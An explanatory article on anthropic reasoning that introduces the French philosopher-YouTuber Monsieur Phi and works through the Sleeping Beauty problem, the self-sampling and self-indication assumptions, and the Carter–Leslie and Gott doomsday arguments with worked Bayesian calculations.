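# Monsieur Phi and anthropic reasoning: Sleeping Beauty and the doomsday argument

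## Who Monsieur Phi is and what self-locating probability means

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer, or from one's place among observers. Two well-known puzzles involve this kind of reasoning. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep on a Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie gave the doomsday argument its usual form. In it, a person reasons from their birth rank, meaning their position in the order of all human births, to the conclusion that humanity will probably die out sooner than they would otherwise have thought.

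Both puzzles are attributed to Monsieur Phi, the YouTube channel of the French philosopher Thibaut Giraud, but this attribution is harder to document than his career.

### Thibaut Giraud and his channel

*Les chaînes YouTube culturelles et scientifiques francophones* (Hutin, 2018) lists Monsieur Phi under philosophy and critical thinking. The inventory covers more than 350 French-language channels and was compiled with the support of the French culture ministry. The channel's own description, which Hutin reproduces, jokingly presents Giraud as a philosophy teacher by day and a YouTuber by night who is on leave from teaching, and so is a YouTuber by day as well. He also kept a blog under the same name. In July 2017 he began a podcast, *Axiome*, with Lê Nguyên Hoang, who explains mathematics and science on the channel Science4All.

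PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists four articles by Thibaut Giraud from between 2011 and 2016, none of them about probability. In *Sémantique formelle et engagement ontologique*, Giraud (2014), who signs as a doctoral student at the Institut Jean Nicod, a research institute in Paris, asks how the formal semantics of a logical language can show what a theory commits its holder to believing exists. Two of the other articles appeared in the journal *Synthese*, one on the semantics of second-order logic and one on "modal Meinongianism", a theory that accounts for contradictory objects such as the round square by placing them in impossible worlds. The author is probably the Thibaut Giraud behind the channel, since the name and discipline match, but the papers don't mention it.

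His book *La Parole aux machines* (Grasset, 2025) is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It opens with the thesis that humans have lost their monopoly on language. In *Robots parleurs*, a May 2026 review, Anselin says Giraud argues that these models do more than parrot fragments of text, because they build internal representations of what the text is about. Giraud defends this as a functionalist, holding that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or in anything else. Anselin admires the explanations but doubts the thesis. He thinks that if speaking requires intention and lived experience, it is much less clear that humans have lost their monopoly. Anselin mentions neither Sleeping Beauty nor the doomsday argument.

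Searches found no video by Giraud on Sleeping Beauty, the doomsday argument or a related puzzle, though one may well exist. The searches did not cover *Axiome*, the podcast he shares with Hoang. Such a discussion would fit there, since Hoang has written a book that bases a whole philosophy of knowledge on Bayes' theorem. Without a recording, there is no sound basis for saying which answer Giraud prefers, so any account of the puzzles has to draw on the literature about them.

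### Credence and Bayes' rule

Both puzzles are about credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads thinks heads exactly as likely as tails. The credence a person holds before taking some piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

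Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) is the posterior, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Suppose it rains on 20 days out of every 100. Of the 20 rainy days, 18 begin with a cloudy morning, as do 24 of the 80 dry days. Before she opens the curtains, a resident should give rain a credence of 0.2. If she then sees clouds, her credence should rise to 18/42, or about 0.43, because 18 of the 42 cloudy mornings fall on rainy days. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

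Cloud is evidence of rain in this town only because it is three times as common on wet mornings as on dry ones (90 percent against 30 percent). If it were equally common on both, the resident's posterior probability of rain after seeing cloud would equal her prior. Much of the dispute over anthropic reasoning is about an awkward case of this, where the evidence is the bare fact "I exist". If that fact is more probable when the world contains many people than when it contains few, a person's existence is evidence for a crowded world. If it isn't, existence alone leaves the prior unchanged.

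### Knowing the world and knowing one's place in it

Uncertainty about rain is uncertainty about the world. Another kind of uncertainty can remain even when someone knows everything about the world. A passenger wakes in the dark on a night train. She knows the route and timetable by heart, and she knows the train is running on time, but she doesn't know whether it is two o'clock or four, so she can't tell which town she is passing through. More information about the railway would not help her, but a clock or a lit station sign would.

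She lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. Such a belief can become false as time passes. Once "The coin landed heads" is true, it stays true, but "Today is Monday" becomes false after a day, and a person who goes on believing it is mistaken even though nothing she learned was wrong. In the rain example, by contrast, the resident gathered evidence about a fixed question.

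Self-location becomes difficult when it mixes with uncertainty about the world. If the passenger is unsure only of the hour at which she woke, she can divide her credence evenly over the possible hours. When one possible world contains more places where a person might find herself than another does, a person who doesn't know which world is real also doesn't know how many candidates there are for being her. Bayes' rule still applies, but it doesn't supply the probabilities that go into it. Two rules for assigning them have become standard.

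### One person or ten

In one thought experiment, experimenters have ten closed, numbered rooms that look the same inside. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they create one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, they create ten people, one in each room. Everyone created knows this procedure, but nobody can see a room number. One of these people wakes up and wonders how the coin landed.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that observers should reason as if they had been drawn at random from all the actual observers in their reference class. The reference class is the set of observers they treat themselves as drawn from, which for now is everybody in the rooms. Because only actual observers count, the draw was from one person if the coin landed heads and from ten if it landed tails. Either way, it was certain to pick somebody who had just woken in an unnumbered room. That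 evidence is equally probable on both hypotheses, so the credence in heads stays at 1/2. The other 1/2 is divided equally among the ten people who exist on tails, with 1/20 for each.

On the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Tails therefore gets ten times the weight of heads:

P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 10) = 1/11

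Repeating the experiment makes the disagreement easier to see. In a thousand tosses, about 500 land heads and produce 500 people, and about 500 land tails and produce 5,000. About half of the experiments came up heads, but only about one in eleven of the 5,500 people lives in a heads experiment. Everyone accepts these numbers but disagrees about which proportion should guide a person who has been through the procedure once and has no other information.

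Now the person turns on the light and sees that she is in room 1. That room is occupied however the coin lands, but she was certain to be in it if the coin landed heads and had only a one in ten chance if it landed tails. Her evidence is therefore ten times as probable on heads, so under both rules she should multiply her odds on heads by ten. Under SSA, her odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, a credence of 10/11 in heads. Under SIA, they go from 1:10 to 1:1, a credence of 1/2, so the discovery cancels her earlier tilt towards tails. The doomsday argument has the same structure, with birth rank in place of the room number.

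Each rule has an uncomfortable consequence, which small changes to the example bring out. Under SIA, if tails creates a billion people instead of ten, a person who wakes should be all but certain that a fair coin landed tails before she has looked at anything, simply because she exists. The problem for SSA appears with the original ten rooms if the experimenters fill room 1 first and then toss the coin to decide whether to fill the other nine. Before the toss, the occupant of room 1, told all this, should have a credence of 10/11 that a fair coin will land heads. SIA gives 1/2 in this case, which seems more reasonable. It is hard to find a rule that avoids both results without giving up something else.

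### The choice of reference class

A defender of SSA can avoid the problem in the untossed coin case by changing the reference class. If the occupant of room 1 includes in her reference class only people who know that they are in room 1, the class has exactly one member whichever way the coin lands. Her evidence is then equally likely on heads and on tails, so her credence in heads goes back to 1/2. But the defender needs a reason for choosing this reference class other than that it gives the desired answer.

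Widening the reference class also changes the answer, even when the coin and the rooms stay the same. Suppose that nine technicians run the original experiment and exist whatever the coin does. The person who wakes in an unnumbered room could treat herself as a random draw from the people in the rooms or from everyone in the building. If the technicians count, there are 10 observers on heads, of whom 1 is in a room, and 19 on tails, of whom 10 are. Finding herself in a room is then evidence for tails, because it has probability 1/10 on heads and 10/19 on tails. Her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 19/119, about 0.16. With a million technicians it falls almost to 1/11, which is SIA's answer.

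SIA avoids this problem. Adding technicians gives more weight to both outcomes but makes it less likely, under either, that she would be in a room, and the two effects cancel. The result is 1/11 whether there are no technicians, nine, or a million, as long as the class includes everyone whose evidence matches hers. This is an advantage because there is no agreed test for who belongs in the class. The doomsday argument, for example, requires deciding whether to include early hominids, infants, or people who have never thought about probability.

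A reference class can also consist of moments of observation instead of people. Sleeping Beauty requires this version because it involves only one person, who is uncertain which of her wakings is the present one. The SIA calculation carries over, with two days in place of the ten rooms. There is one waking on heads and there are two on tails, so heads gets 1/3. *La Belle au bois dormant*, a French paper on the puzzle, works through what should happen if someone then tells Beauty that it is Monday. Monday has a probability of 2/3 on this way of counting and is certain given heads, so Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of (1/3 × 1) / (2/3), or 1/2. The news raises her probability of heads, as the light switch did for the woman in room 1.

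## The Sleeping Beauty problem: one half or one third

Thirders weight Beauty's wakings equally, so they say her credence in heads should be 1/3. Halfers say it should be 1/2 and see no reason to weight the wakings equally.

Beauty hears all the rules on Sunday. The experimenters wake her on Monday however the coin lands, and again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget the Monday waking, so she can't tell the two apart. Each time she wakes, the experimenters ask for her credence in heads.

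Robert Stalnaker named the problem after learning of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included it in a 1997 paper on decisions with imperfect memory, giving reasons for both answers but choosing neither. Philosophers began to take it seriously after Elga (2000) argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*.

### Elga's argument for one third

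There is a quick argument for 1/3. If the experimenters repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads. Elga mentions this, but his main argument needs neither repetition nor bets. When Beauty wakes, she knows she is in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin lands heads and today is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and today is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and today is Tuesday.

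Only H1 involves heads, so her credence in heads is simply her credence in H1.

Elga begins with the two tails situations. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would know she was in T1 or T2. Because these feel the same from the inside and the world is the same in both, she should divide her credence evenly between them. Learning "tails" would rule out H1 without changing the relative probability of T1 and T2, so she should also consider them equally likely before she learns it.

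He then compares the two Monday situations. Since the experimenters wake Beauty on Monday in any case, they could leave the toss until Monday night, and Elga says this delay should make no difference to her credence. Suppose they wait and tell her on Monday what day it is. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. That is only possible if H1 and T1 were equally likely before she learned the day. All three situations are therefore equally likely, each with probability 1/3.

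Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and it is strange that it should change, since Elga agrees that she has learned nothing that rules out a way the world might be. She always knew they would wake her. He says her credence changes because the date has become relevant to the coin. If today is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, and if it is Tuesday, it should be 0. Monday has a probability of 2/3, so the weighted average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

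This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. In the form Elga uses, a person who is certain she will have a particular credence tomorrow, without learning anything or suffering a mental mishap in between, should already have it today. Elga takes Beauty to be a counterexample. In his survey *La Belle au bois dormant*, Laurent Delabre doubts that the conflict is real. On Monday the drug hasn't affected Beauty's memory, but she can't know that. She has lost track of the date just as she would have if the drug had already worked, which looks much like a mental mishap.

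### Lewis's reply and the news that it is Monday

David Lewis replied in 2001 that if Beauty has learned nothing relevant to the coin, as Elga admits, her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Lewis agrees with Elga that T1 and T2 are equally likely, so he gives each 1/4. He rejects Elga's claim that H1 and T1 are equally likely, which he thinks rests on an intuition about the Monday case.

His answer has an odd consequence when the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. She had given Monday a probability of 3/4, and Monday was certain if the coin landed heads, so Bayes' rule gives

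P(heads | Monday) = (1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 2/3

The table compares this with the thirder's answer and with that of "double halfers", who keep 1/2 throughout.

| Position | H1 | T1 | T2 | Credence in heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer following Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Thirders and Lewis agree that learning it is Monday doubles the odds of heads. But Lewis's Beauty starts at even odds, so she ends up at two to one. If the toss is on Monday night, she spends Monday afternoon two-thirds confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. The experimenter, who also knows it is Monday, assigns heads a probability of 1/2. If tails led to a million wakings, the halfer's credence in heads on learning that it is the first day would be about 0.999999.

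Lewis knew about this consequence and accepted it. In his view, a person who knows the chance of an event should normally set her credence equal to that chance, but not if she also has evidence about how the event turns out. For example, a gambler who hears from a reliable prophet how tomorrow's toss will land shouldn't keep her credence at 1/2. Lewis treats "it is Monday" as evidence of this kind. Until she hears it, Beauty thinks she may be in a Tuesday waking, which can only happen if the coin lands tails. She then learns that she isn't in one.

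Delabre discusses an analogy that the philosopher Paul Franceschi once used to make 2/3 seem less strange. An urn contains a red ball and a green ball, and a coin is tossed before one is drawn. If it lands heads, the green ball is hidden and the draw must produce red, but if it lands tails, either ball may come out. Someone who draws red should raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, and nobody finds this puzzling. Delabre objects that only one ball comes out of the urn, while on tails both of Beauty's wakings actually happen. Franceschi seems to have given up the analogy.

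Delabre also gives a variant that makes Lewis's answer harder to accept. Suppose that on tails the experimenters hide a rose behind Beauty's pillow while she sleeps on Tuesday, instead of waking her. On Monday she should surely give a probability of 1/2 to finding a rose later. Now replace the rose with a second waking, and tell her it is Monday. It is hard to see why tails should become less likely just because she would be woken again on Tuesday. I think this is a serious problem for Lewis, because his explanation depends on Beauty having earlier wondered whether it was Tuesday, and by Monday afternoon she knows the answer.

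### Keeping one half throughout

Double halfers avoid the 2/3 by giving up the usual way of updating. As Delabre explains it, Christopher Meacham proposes that when Beauty rules out a situation, its probability should go only to other situations in the same possible world. Learning that it is Monday rules out T2, so T2's probability of 1/4 goes entirely to T1. Heads and tails then each have probability 1/2. Meacham admits that the rule causes trouble in other cases.

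*Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2006) also rejects both standard answers and offers a "hybrid" model. According to Delabre, Bostrom treats the Beauty who knows it is Monday as a different stage of the person from the Beauty who doesn't. Before the announcement, she assigned no probability to being the informed stage, so she has no prior for Bayes' rule to update. Darren Bradley objects that this leaves Bostrom with no rule for setting the new credences, so he can choose the answer he wants.

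Bostrom's model also gives answers between 1/3 and 1/2 when the experimenters repeat the experiment without letting Beauty keep track of the runs. With two runs, there are four equally likely pairs of tosses. If both tosses land heads, all her wakings follow heads. If only one does, a third of her wakings follow heads, and if neither does, none do. The average is (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 5/12, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. Lev Vaidman and Simon Saunders had already cited intermediate values like these as a sign that the halfer position is inconsistent.

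### Whether waking up is evidence

Many later thirders think Elga conceded too much, and that Beauty does learn something when she wakes. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of 1/2, makes the halfer's case against them by applying Bayes' rule to the fact that Beauty wakes. She was certain to wake whether the coin landed heads or tails, so waking doesn't change her credence. To get 1/3 this way, a thirder would apparently have to say that Beauty might not have woken if the coin landed heads, which contradicts the rules of the experiment.

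Terry Horgan answers, as Delabre explains, that "I am awake during the experiment" was certain but "I am awake today" was not. Once Beauty has lost track of the date, the four combinations of coin and day each have a probability of 1/4. She would be asleep if the coin landed heads and today were Tuesday, so being awake rules that combination out. The other three remain equally likely, which gives heads a probability of 1/3. Joel Pust objects that Beauty can never give a positive probability to being asleep now, since she has to be awake to assign probabilities.

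*Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) avoids this objection by introducing an outsider, Prince Probability, who doesn't know what day it is and may find Beauty awake or asleep. Suppose the experiment lasts 48 hours and each waking lasts 12. Beauty is awake for a quarter of the time on heads and half the time on tails. The Prince starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads. If he opens the door at a random moment and sees her awake, he should lower it to 1/3, and if he finds her asleep, he should raise it to 3/5. The paper concludes that Beauty, too, has useful extra information when she wakes. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) develops the same argument and adds that a Beauty who knew she was dreaming should agree with a Prince who finds her asleep.

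The argument is appealing because Beauty and the Prince can talk to each other, and once they have, it is odd for him to say 1/3 while she says 1/2 about the same coin. But a halfer can reply that they got their evidence differently. The Prince could have found Beauty asleep, whereas she could not have observed herself asleep.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, tries to close this gap by letting Beauty herself form a credence before she wakes. In this version she has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. The dream gives her no evidence about the toss, so by Lewis's own reasoning her credence in heads should still be 1/2. But while dreaming she doesn't know what day it is, so part of that 1/2 goes to the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule that possibility out, and her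 credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If in the dream she considered the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, it falls to exactly 1/3.

Lewis's followers could say that a Beauty who dreams is in a different situation from one who doesn't. Ackermans answers that remembering an uninformative dream is no evidence about the coin, and that a Beauty who hasn't dreamed could work out what she would have believed after a dream and adopt that credence.

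According to Ackermans, the best remaining defence of the halfer answer builds on a 2025 argument by Schwarz, in which Beauty chooses on Sunday the updating rule that she expects to make her later credences most accurate on average. The result of Schwarz's rule depends on which memories the experimenters erase, a detail most writers had ignored. The rule gives 1/2 if they erase Monday's memories only on tails, 1/3 if they erase them on heads as well, and 3/7 if they also erase Tuesday's. Ackermans repairs the rule so that it gives 1/2 in all three cases, but argues that the motivation for the rule then counts against the halfer answer.

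### What the bets show

It is tempting to settle the matter with money. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if the coin landed heads, and Beauty can buy one at price p every time she wakes. On heads she buys one ticket and gains 1 − p. On tails she buys two and loses 2p. She breaks even when

1/2 × (1 − p) − 1/2 × 2p = 0, so p = 1/3

If the seller offers only one ticket per experiment, she loses p on tails instead of 2p:

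1/2 × (1 − p) − 1/2 × p = 0, so p = 1/2

Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist at the University of Lille, presented a similar pair of bets in his column in Pour la Science (2003). Beauty wins 1,000 euros each time she correctly guesses how the coin landed. Over 100 weeks, always guessing heads earns her about 50,000 euros and always guessing tails about 100,000, which seems to confirm the thirder's answer. The laboratory's director then stops offering the bet on Tuesdays to save money. Now both guesses earn about 50,000 euros, which seems to confirm the halfer's answer.

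Delahaye, a thirder, explains the director's bet by pointing out that the offer is information. Beauty knows that nobody offers bets on Tuesday, so she can infer from an offer that it is Monday, and her credence in heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2. This works for the director's bet, but the seller can remove the clue by offering a ticket at every waking and cancelling Tuesday's afterwards, and the fair price is still 1/2. A thirder can explain that too, because she gives 1/3 to each situation and knows that a ticket bought in T2 costs her nothing. Her expected gain is 1/3 × (1 − p) − 1/3 × p, which is zero when p = 1/2.

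A halfer can also arrive at the other price. She gives heads 1/2, but if every ticket counts, she will pay only 1/3 because she buys two tickets on tails. If she ignored the second purchase and paid 50 cents per ticket, she would lose 25 cents per experiment on average. Thirders can fairly say that a credence ought to guide a single bet without this adjustment. But a spectator who stayed awake throughout would also pay only 1/3 for a heads ticket if the seller charged double on tails, and nobody would conclude that the spectator's credence in heads was 1/3. The two prices differ because the payoffs differ, and both are compatible with either credence. Delabre reports that philosophers have built more elaborate betting schemes to settle the question, and that others have criticized those too.

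### Magnifying glasses and what to count

Besides his argument about money, Delahaye defends 1/3 by comparing the experiment with one that has no Tuesday. On heads, the experimenters wake Beauty on Monday. On tails, they toss again and wake her only if the second toss is also tails. She sleeps through half of the tails results, so when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 2/3, even though the coin is fair. Delahaye calls this a filter effect, like a net whose holes let half of the small fish escape. He finds the opposite in the original experiment, a magnifying-glass effect, because Beauty sees each tails result twice.

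Delabre accepts the filter but finds the magnifying glass less convincing. In the experiment without a Tuesday, Beauty might have slept through, so waking is ordinary evidence and Bayes' rule gives 2/3 directly. In the original she was bound to wake, and the comparison works only if a second waking counts as a second sighting of the coin, which halfers deny. Franceschi, for example, would count the two tails wakings as half an object each, because the rules never allow one without the other, and this gives 1/2 even if the experiment is repeated endlessly.

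*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that some writers consider the problem ill-posed or indeterminate. Berry Groisman, whom Delabre discusses, thinks the answer depends on whether one counts tosses or wakings. Delabre isn't satisfied with this, since the experimenters ask only about the coin and their question seems clear. His answer is 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns the day. He thinks a person who has lost track of the date naturally locates herself in the experiment as a whole, and starts thinking in days only once she knows which day it is. He concedes that thirders may find this complicated.

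French discussion of the puzzle has continued since his survey. *Insaisissable Belle au bois dormant* (2015), an article in the journal *Philosophia Scientiae*, examines three attempted solutions. The first uses frequencies to settle the question where Bayesian reasoning reaches a limit. The second looks for new rules of belief revision through an analogy with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and the contestant must decide whether to switch. The third, the "lesson of the companions", encourages rational people to share their probability estimates and bring them into agreement.

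## The Carter–Leslie doomsday argument

Brandon Carter presented the doomsday argument in a lecture in 1983 but left it out of the printed version. John Leslie, who credits Carter with the idea, first published it in 1989. In *Machines, prédictions et fin du monde* (1993), Delahaye wonders whether Carter left it out because he feared shocking people or because he wasn't sure the reasoning was right. He also notes that nearly everyone rejects the argument on first hearing, and that the conclusion bothers them more than the reasoning does.

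Delahaye explains the argument with two hypotheses about the year 2150. If humanity dies out before then, about one in ten of all the humans who ever live will have been alive in the 1990s. If it survives and keeps multiplying, the proportion might be one in 1,000. Someone alive in 1993 has therefore observed something 100 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. If they initially gave extinction before 2150 a probability of 1 percent, Bayes' rule raises it to 50.25 percent, even though they have learned nothing new about nuclear weapons or epidemics.

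### From birth rank to extinction

Later versions mostly use birth rank instead of a decade. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom* (2024), sets out a standard comparison before criticizing it. Either 100 billion humans will ever live or 100 trillion will, and about 50 billion have lived so far. Under SSA, the probability of having any particular rank is 1 in 100 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 100 trillion on the larger. A rank of 50 billion is possible either way, but it is 1,000 times as probable on the smaller total. With equal priors,

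P(small total | rank) = (1/2 × 1/10¹¹) / (1/2 × 1/10¹¹ + 1/2 × 1/10¹⁴) ≈ 0.999

The smaller total can end up likely even with a more hopeful prior. Someone who initially gives it a 1 percent chance has odds of 1:99. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1000:99, or a probability of about 91 percent.

The exact rank hardly matters as long as it is no higher than either total. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) uses a figure of 110 billion people so far, which would rule out the smaller total. Doubling both totals fixes this without changing the factor of 1,000.

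SIA removes the shift completely. As Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, explains, it first makes the larger total 1,000 times more probable relative to the smaller one. The birth rank then makes it 1,000 times less probable, which restores the prior:

P(total N | rank) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

| Prior for the smaller total | After birth rank, under SSA | After birth rank, under SIA |
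|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The last row shows that a person who was extremely confident of a long future can accept the whole calculation and still expect one, because the argument concerns how far to revise an estimate.

### Birth rank as a Monday announcement

The same arithmetic applies to Sleeping Beauty on a smaller scale. Heads, with its single waking, corresponds to early extinction, and tails corresponds to a long future. Learning that it is Monday is like learning that one's birth rank is low. If tails led to 1,000 wakings instead of two, a follower of Lewis who learned that this was the first waking would raise their confidence in heads from 1/2 to 99.9 percent, and a thirder would raise theirs from 1/1001 to 1/2.

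This is why *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* treats the two disputes as one, arguing that halfers face results just like the doomsday argument and that only SIA avoids them. But the argument relies on ordinary Bayesian updating, which double halfers have already given up. They could therefore refuse the doomsday shift without adopting SIA, but they would need to defend their updating rule.

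Beauty doesn't know the day until somebody tells her, whereas a person considering the doomsday argument hasn't gone through a period of wondering whether they are the fifty-billionth human or the fifty-trillionth. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think this difference is harmless. They calculate the probability that a person with all of the reasoner's actual memories exists and is the one doing the reasoning, so the reasoner needn't pretend that she once forgot her birth rank and then learned it.

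### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of his own in *Nature* in 1993. It needs no rival hypotheses, only the assumption that one is observing something at a random moment in its existence. There is a 95 percent chance that such a moment falls in the middle 95 percent. At the early edge of that stretch, 2.5 percent of the total has passed and 97.5 percent remains, which is 39 times as much. At the late edge it is the other way round. So, with 95 percent confidence,

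past / 39 < future < 39 × past

Gott put the age of the human species at 200,000 years and estimated that it would last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more. Counting people instead of years gives a gloomier answer. If 70 billion people have lived so far, between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion are still to be born, and the current birthrate probably won't last more than 19,000 years.

*A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* (2002), an annotated reading list on the far future of the universe, describes Gott's version as "rather fragile". Olum explains that Gott at first left out priors, so his method gave the same interval whatever else one knew about the thing. Gott later added a prior that treats every tenfold range of durations as equally likely, up to an enormous limit. Olum points out that this prior would have given the Berlin Wall, when it was new, only about a one in a million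 chance of lasting between one and 100,000 years.

The other weakness is that an observer is more likely to come across something long-lasting, because it is around for longer. Allowing for this cancels Gott's effect, just as SIA cancels the doomsday shift. The observer then learns only that the total duration is at least the time already passed.

Gott's method still predicted the length of Broadway runs well. Olum checked shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that, beyond a peak at 50 to 100 days, long runs become rarer at nearly the rate that would make Gott's two mistakes cancel out. The mistakes don't cancel out for new shows. In one case, the method gave a 97.5 percent chance of closing within 156 days, but the actual figure was 78 percent.

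Carter and Leslie's version avoids the first weakness because it starts from whatever prior the evidence about actual dangers supports, but the second weakness is harder to avoid.

### Who counts as human

It isn't obvious that the reference class should be humans. *Une Solution pour l'Argument de l'Apocalypse* (Franceschi, 1998) quotes William Eckhardt, who asked, "Isn't a random human a rather exceptional vertebrate?" Eckhardt also imagined a future in which the human race consists of brains inside robots.

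Leslie replied that people may choose the class that interests them, provided they are clear about it and adjust their priors to match. He would include three-armed descendants if they stayed well above the intelligence of chimpanzees. Anyone who wished could leave out future beings with an IQ above 5,000 and call them demigods. But he set limits, because everyone is exceptionally early among the humans born on or after their own birthday, and he didn't want people to conclude from this that the end was near.

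Franceschi argues that if the reference class can be widened to the whole genus *Homo*, a similar principle allows it to be narrowed, for example to a group within *Homo sapiens* defined by the arrival of the computer. A referee he quotes commented that the argument would still work for such a group, but "it will lose its terror", because the group could disappear while a slightly different kind of human carried on. In *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (2002), Franceschi instead objects that Carter and Leslie, as well as critics such as Eckhardt, rely on an inaccurate analogy with the human situation. He offers a new model that contains both of theirs.

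Brewer and colleagues think the problem is only apparent, as long as the class is large enough for the question. A person can run the argument for *Homo sapiens* and then for all of *Homo*. Each time, the probability of her evidence is inversely proportional to the total size of the class. Her rank is higher in the wider class, so the forecast for that class is more optimistic. The two results don't conflict because they concern different populations.

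That works when the question changes along with the class, but it is less convincing when somebody widens the class and still asks about humans. Suppose she includes 100 trillion non-human observers who exist whatever happens to humanity. The two totals are then 100.1 trillion and 200 trillion, and her evidence is only about twice as probable under the smaller total, rather than 1,000 times as probable. With equal priors, the probability of the smaller total still rises, but only to 67 percent instead of 99.9.

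A critic could eliminate the shift by excluding future people. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* calls this "strangely parochial" and argues that it ignores evidence. A small total guarantees that a person will be early and a large total doesn't, so being early should favor a small total unless large totals were more probable to begin with.

### Schwarz's two complaints and his repair

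Schwarz, who teaches the doomsday argument, finds the standard version full of distractions, one of which is that it allows only two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live. Suppose instead that every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ is equally probable at the start. After a person takes her birth rank into account, the probability of each total that is still possible is inversely proportional to its size. A total of exactly 100 billion is then 1,000 times as probable as a total of exactly 100 trillion. But there are far more large totals than small ones, and the 1,000 totals just above 100 trillion are together about as probable as 100 billion. On these assumptions, the chance that most humans are still to come is more than 99 percent.

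A defender can answer that the shift still occurs and is huge. Considering her rank lowers the person's median estimate of the total from 5 × 10⁹⁹ to about 2 × 10⁵⁵. The result is reassuring because the prior was absurdly optimistic, and no one who has thought about extinction would start with that prior.

Schwarz's other objection is that people know much more than their birth rank. If a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, one expects it to keep growing for a while, and the growth of the human population likewise favours larger totals. But people also know that such growth can't continue for long. Schwarz finds it very hard to say what this evidence supports overall. Carter and Leslie can include it in the prior, but a precise figure such as 99.9 percent is then only as reliable as the guess behind it.

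Schwarz's own version removes both distractions. Humans have built a device whose effect depends on a certain digit of a physical constant, which no one has yet been able to measure. If the digit is even, the device will kill everyone; otherwise, it will guarantee that humanity survives among the planets for millions of years. There are only two possibilities, and it seems reasonable to give each a probability of 1/2. Yet the doomsday argument makes it almost certain that the digit is even. This is much harder to believe than a general warning about extinction, because the right probability is obvious.

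Bostrom invented a similar story about Adam and Eve, who know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam would rather not go hunting, so they resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. By doomsday reasoning, Adam can confidently expect the deer, since otherwise he would be one of the first two people out of billions. Bostrom accepts that Adam would be reasoning correctly, and says that probabilistic reasoning will always mislead some people in unusual circumstances. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that this misses the point, because Adam's confidence is unjustified whether or not the deer appears.

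### The price of SIA

SIA gives the sensible answer in both stories. It assigns more weight to the larger future, which cancels the evidence that an early rank provides for the smaller one, so the digit is as likely to be odd as even.

Delahaye found an everyday case where this kind of cancellation is plainly correct. Suppose that 1 percent of babies die in their first year and the rest live for 70 years on average. A baby who copied Leslie's reasoning would think it was certain to be under one if it was going to die that year, but had only a 1 in 70 chance of being under one otherwise. It would then raise its estimated risk of dying that year from 1 percent to about 41 percent, which is absurd. Leslie agreed that the baby shouldn't do this, but said that the 1 percent comes from objective statistics, whereas the risk of human extinction is a subjective estimate that people are free to revise.

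His reply overlooks a simpler explanation. Both kinds of baby exist, and the long-lived ones account for nearly all the years lived. A random moment of life therefore almost certainly belongs to a long-lived person, and learning that it falls in the first year brings the risk of early death back to 1 percent. Leslie could say that humanity is different because there is only one humanity. According to Olum, Leslie accepts that the doomsday argument fails if many populations of different sizes exist. The dispute is about whether a population that only might have existed should count in the same way.

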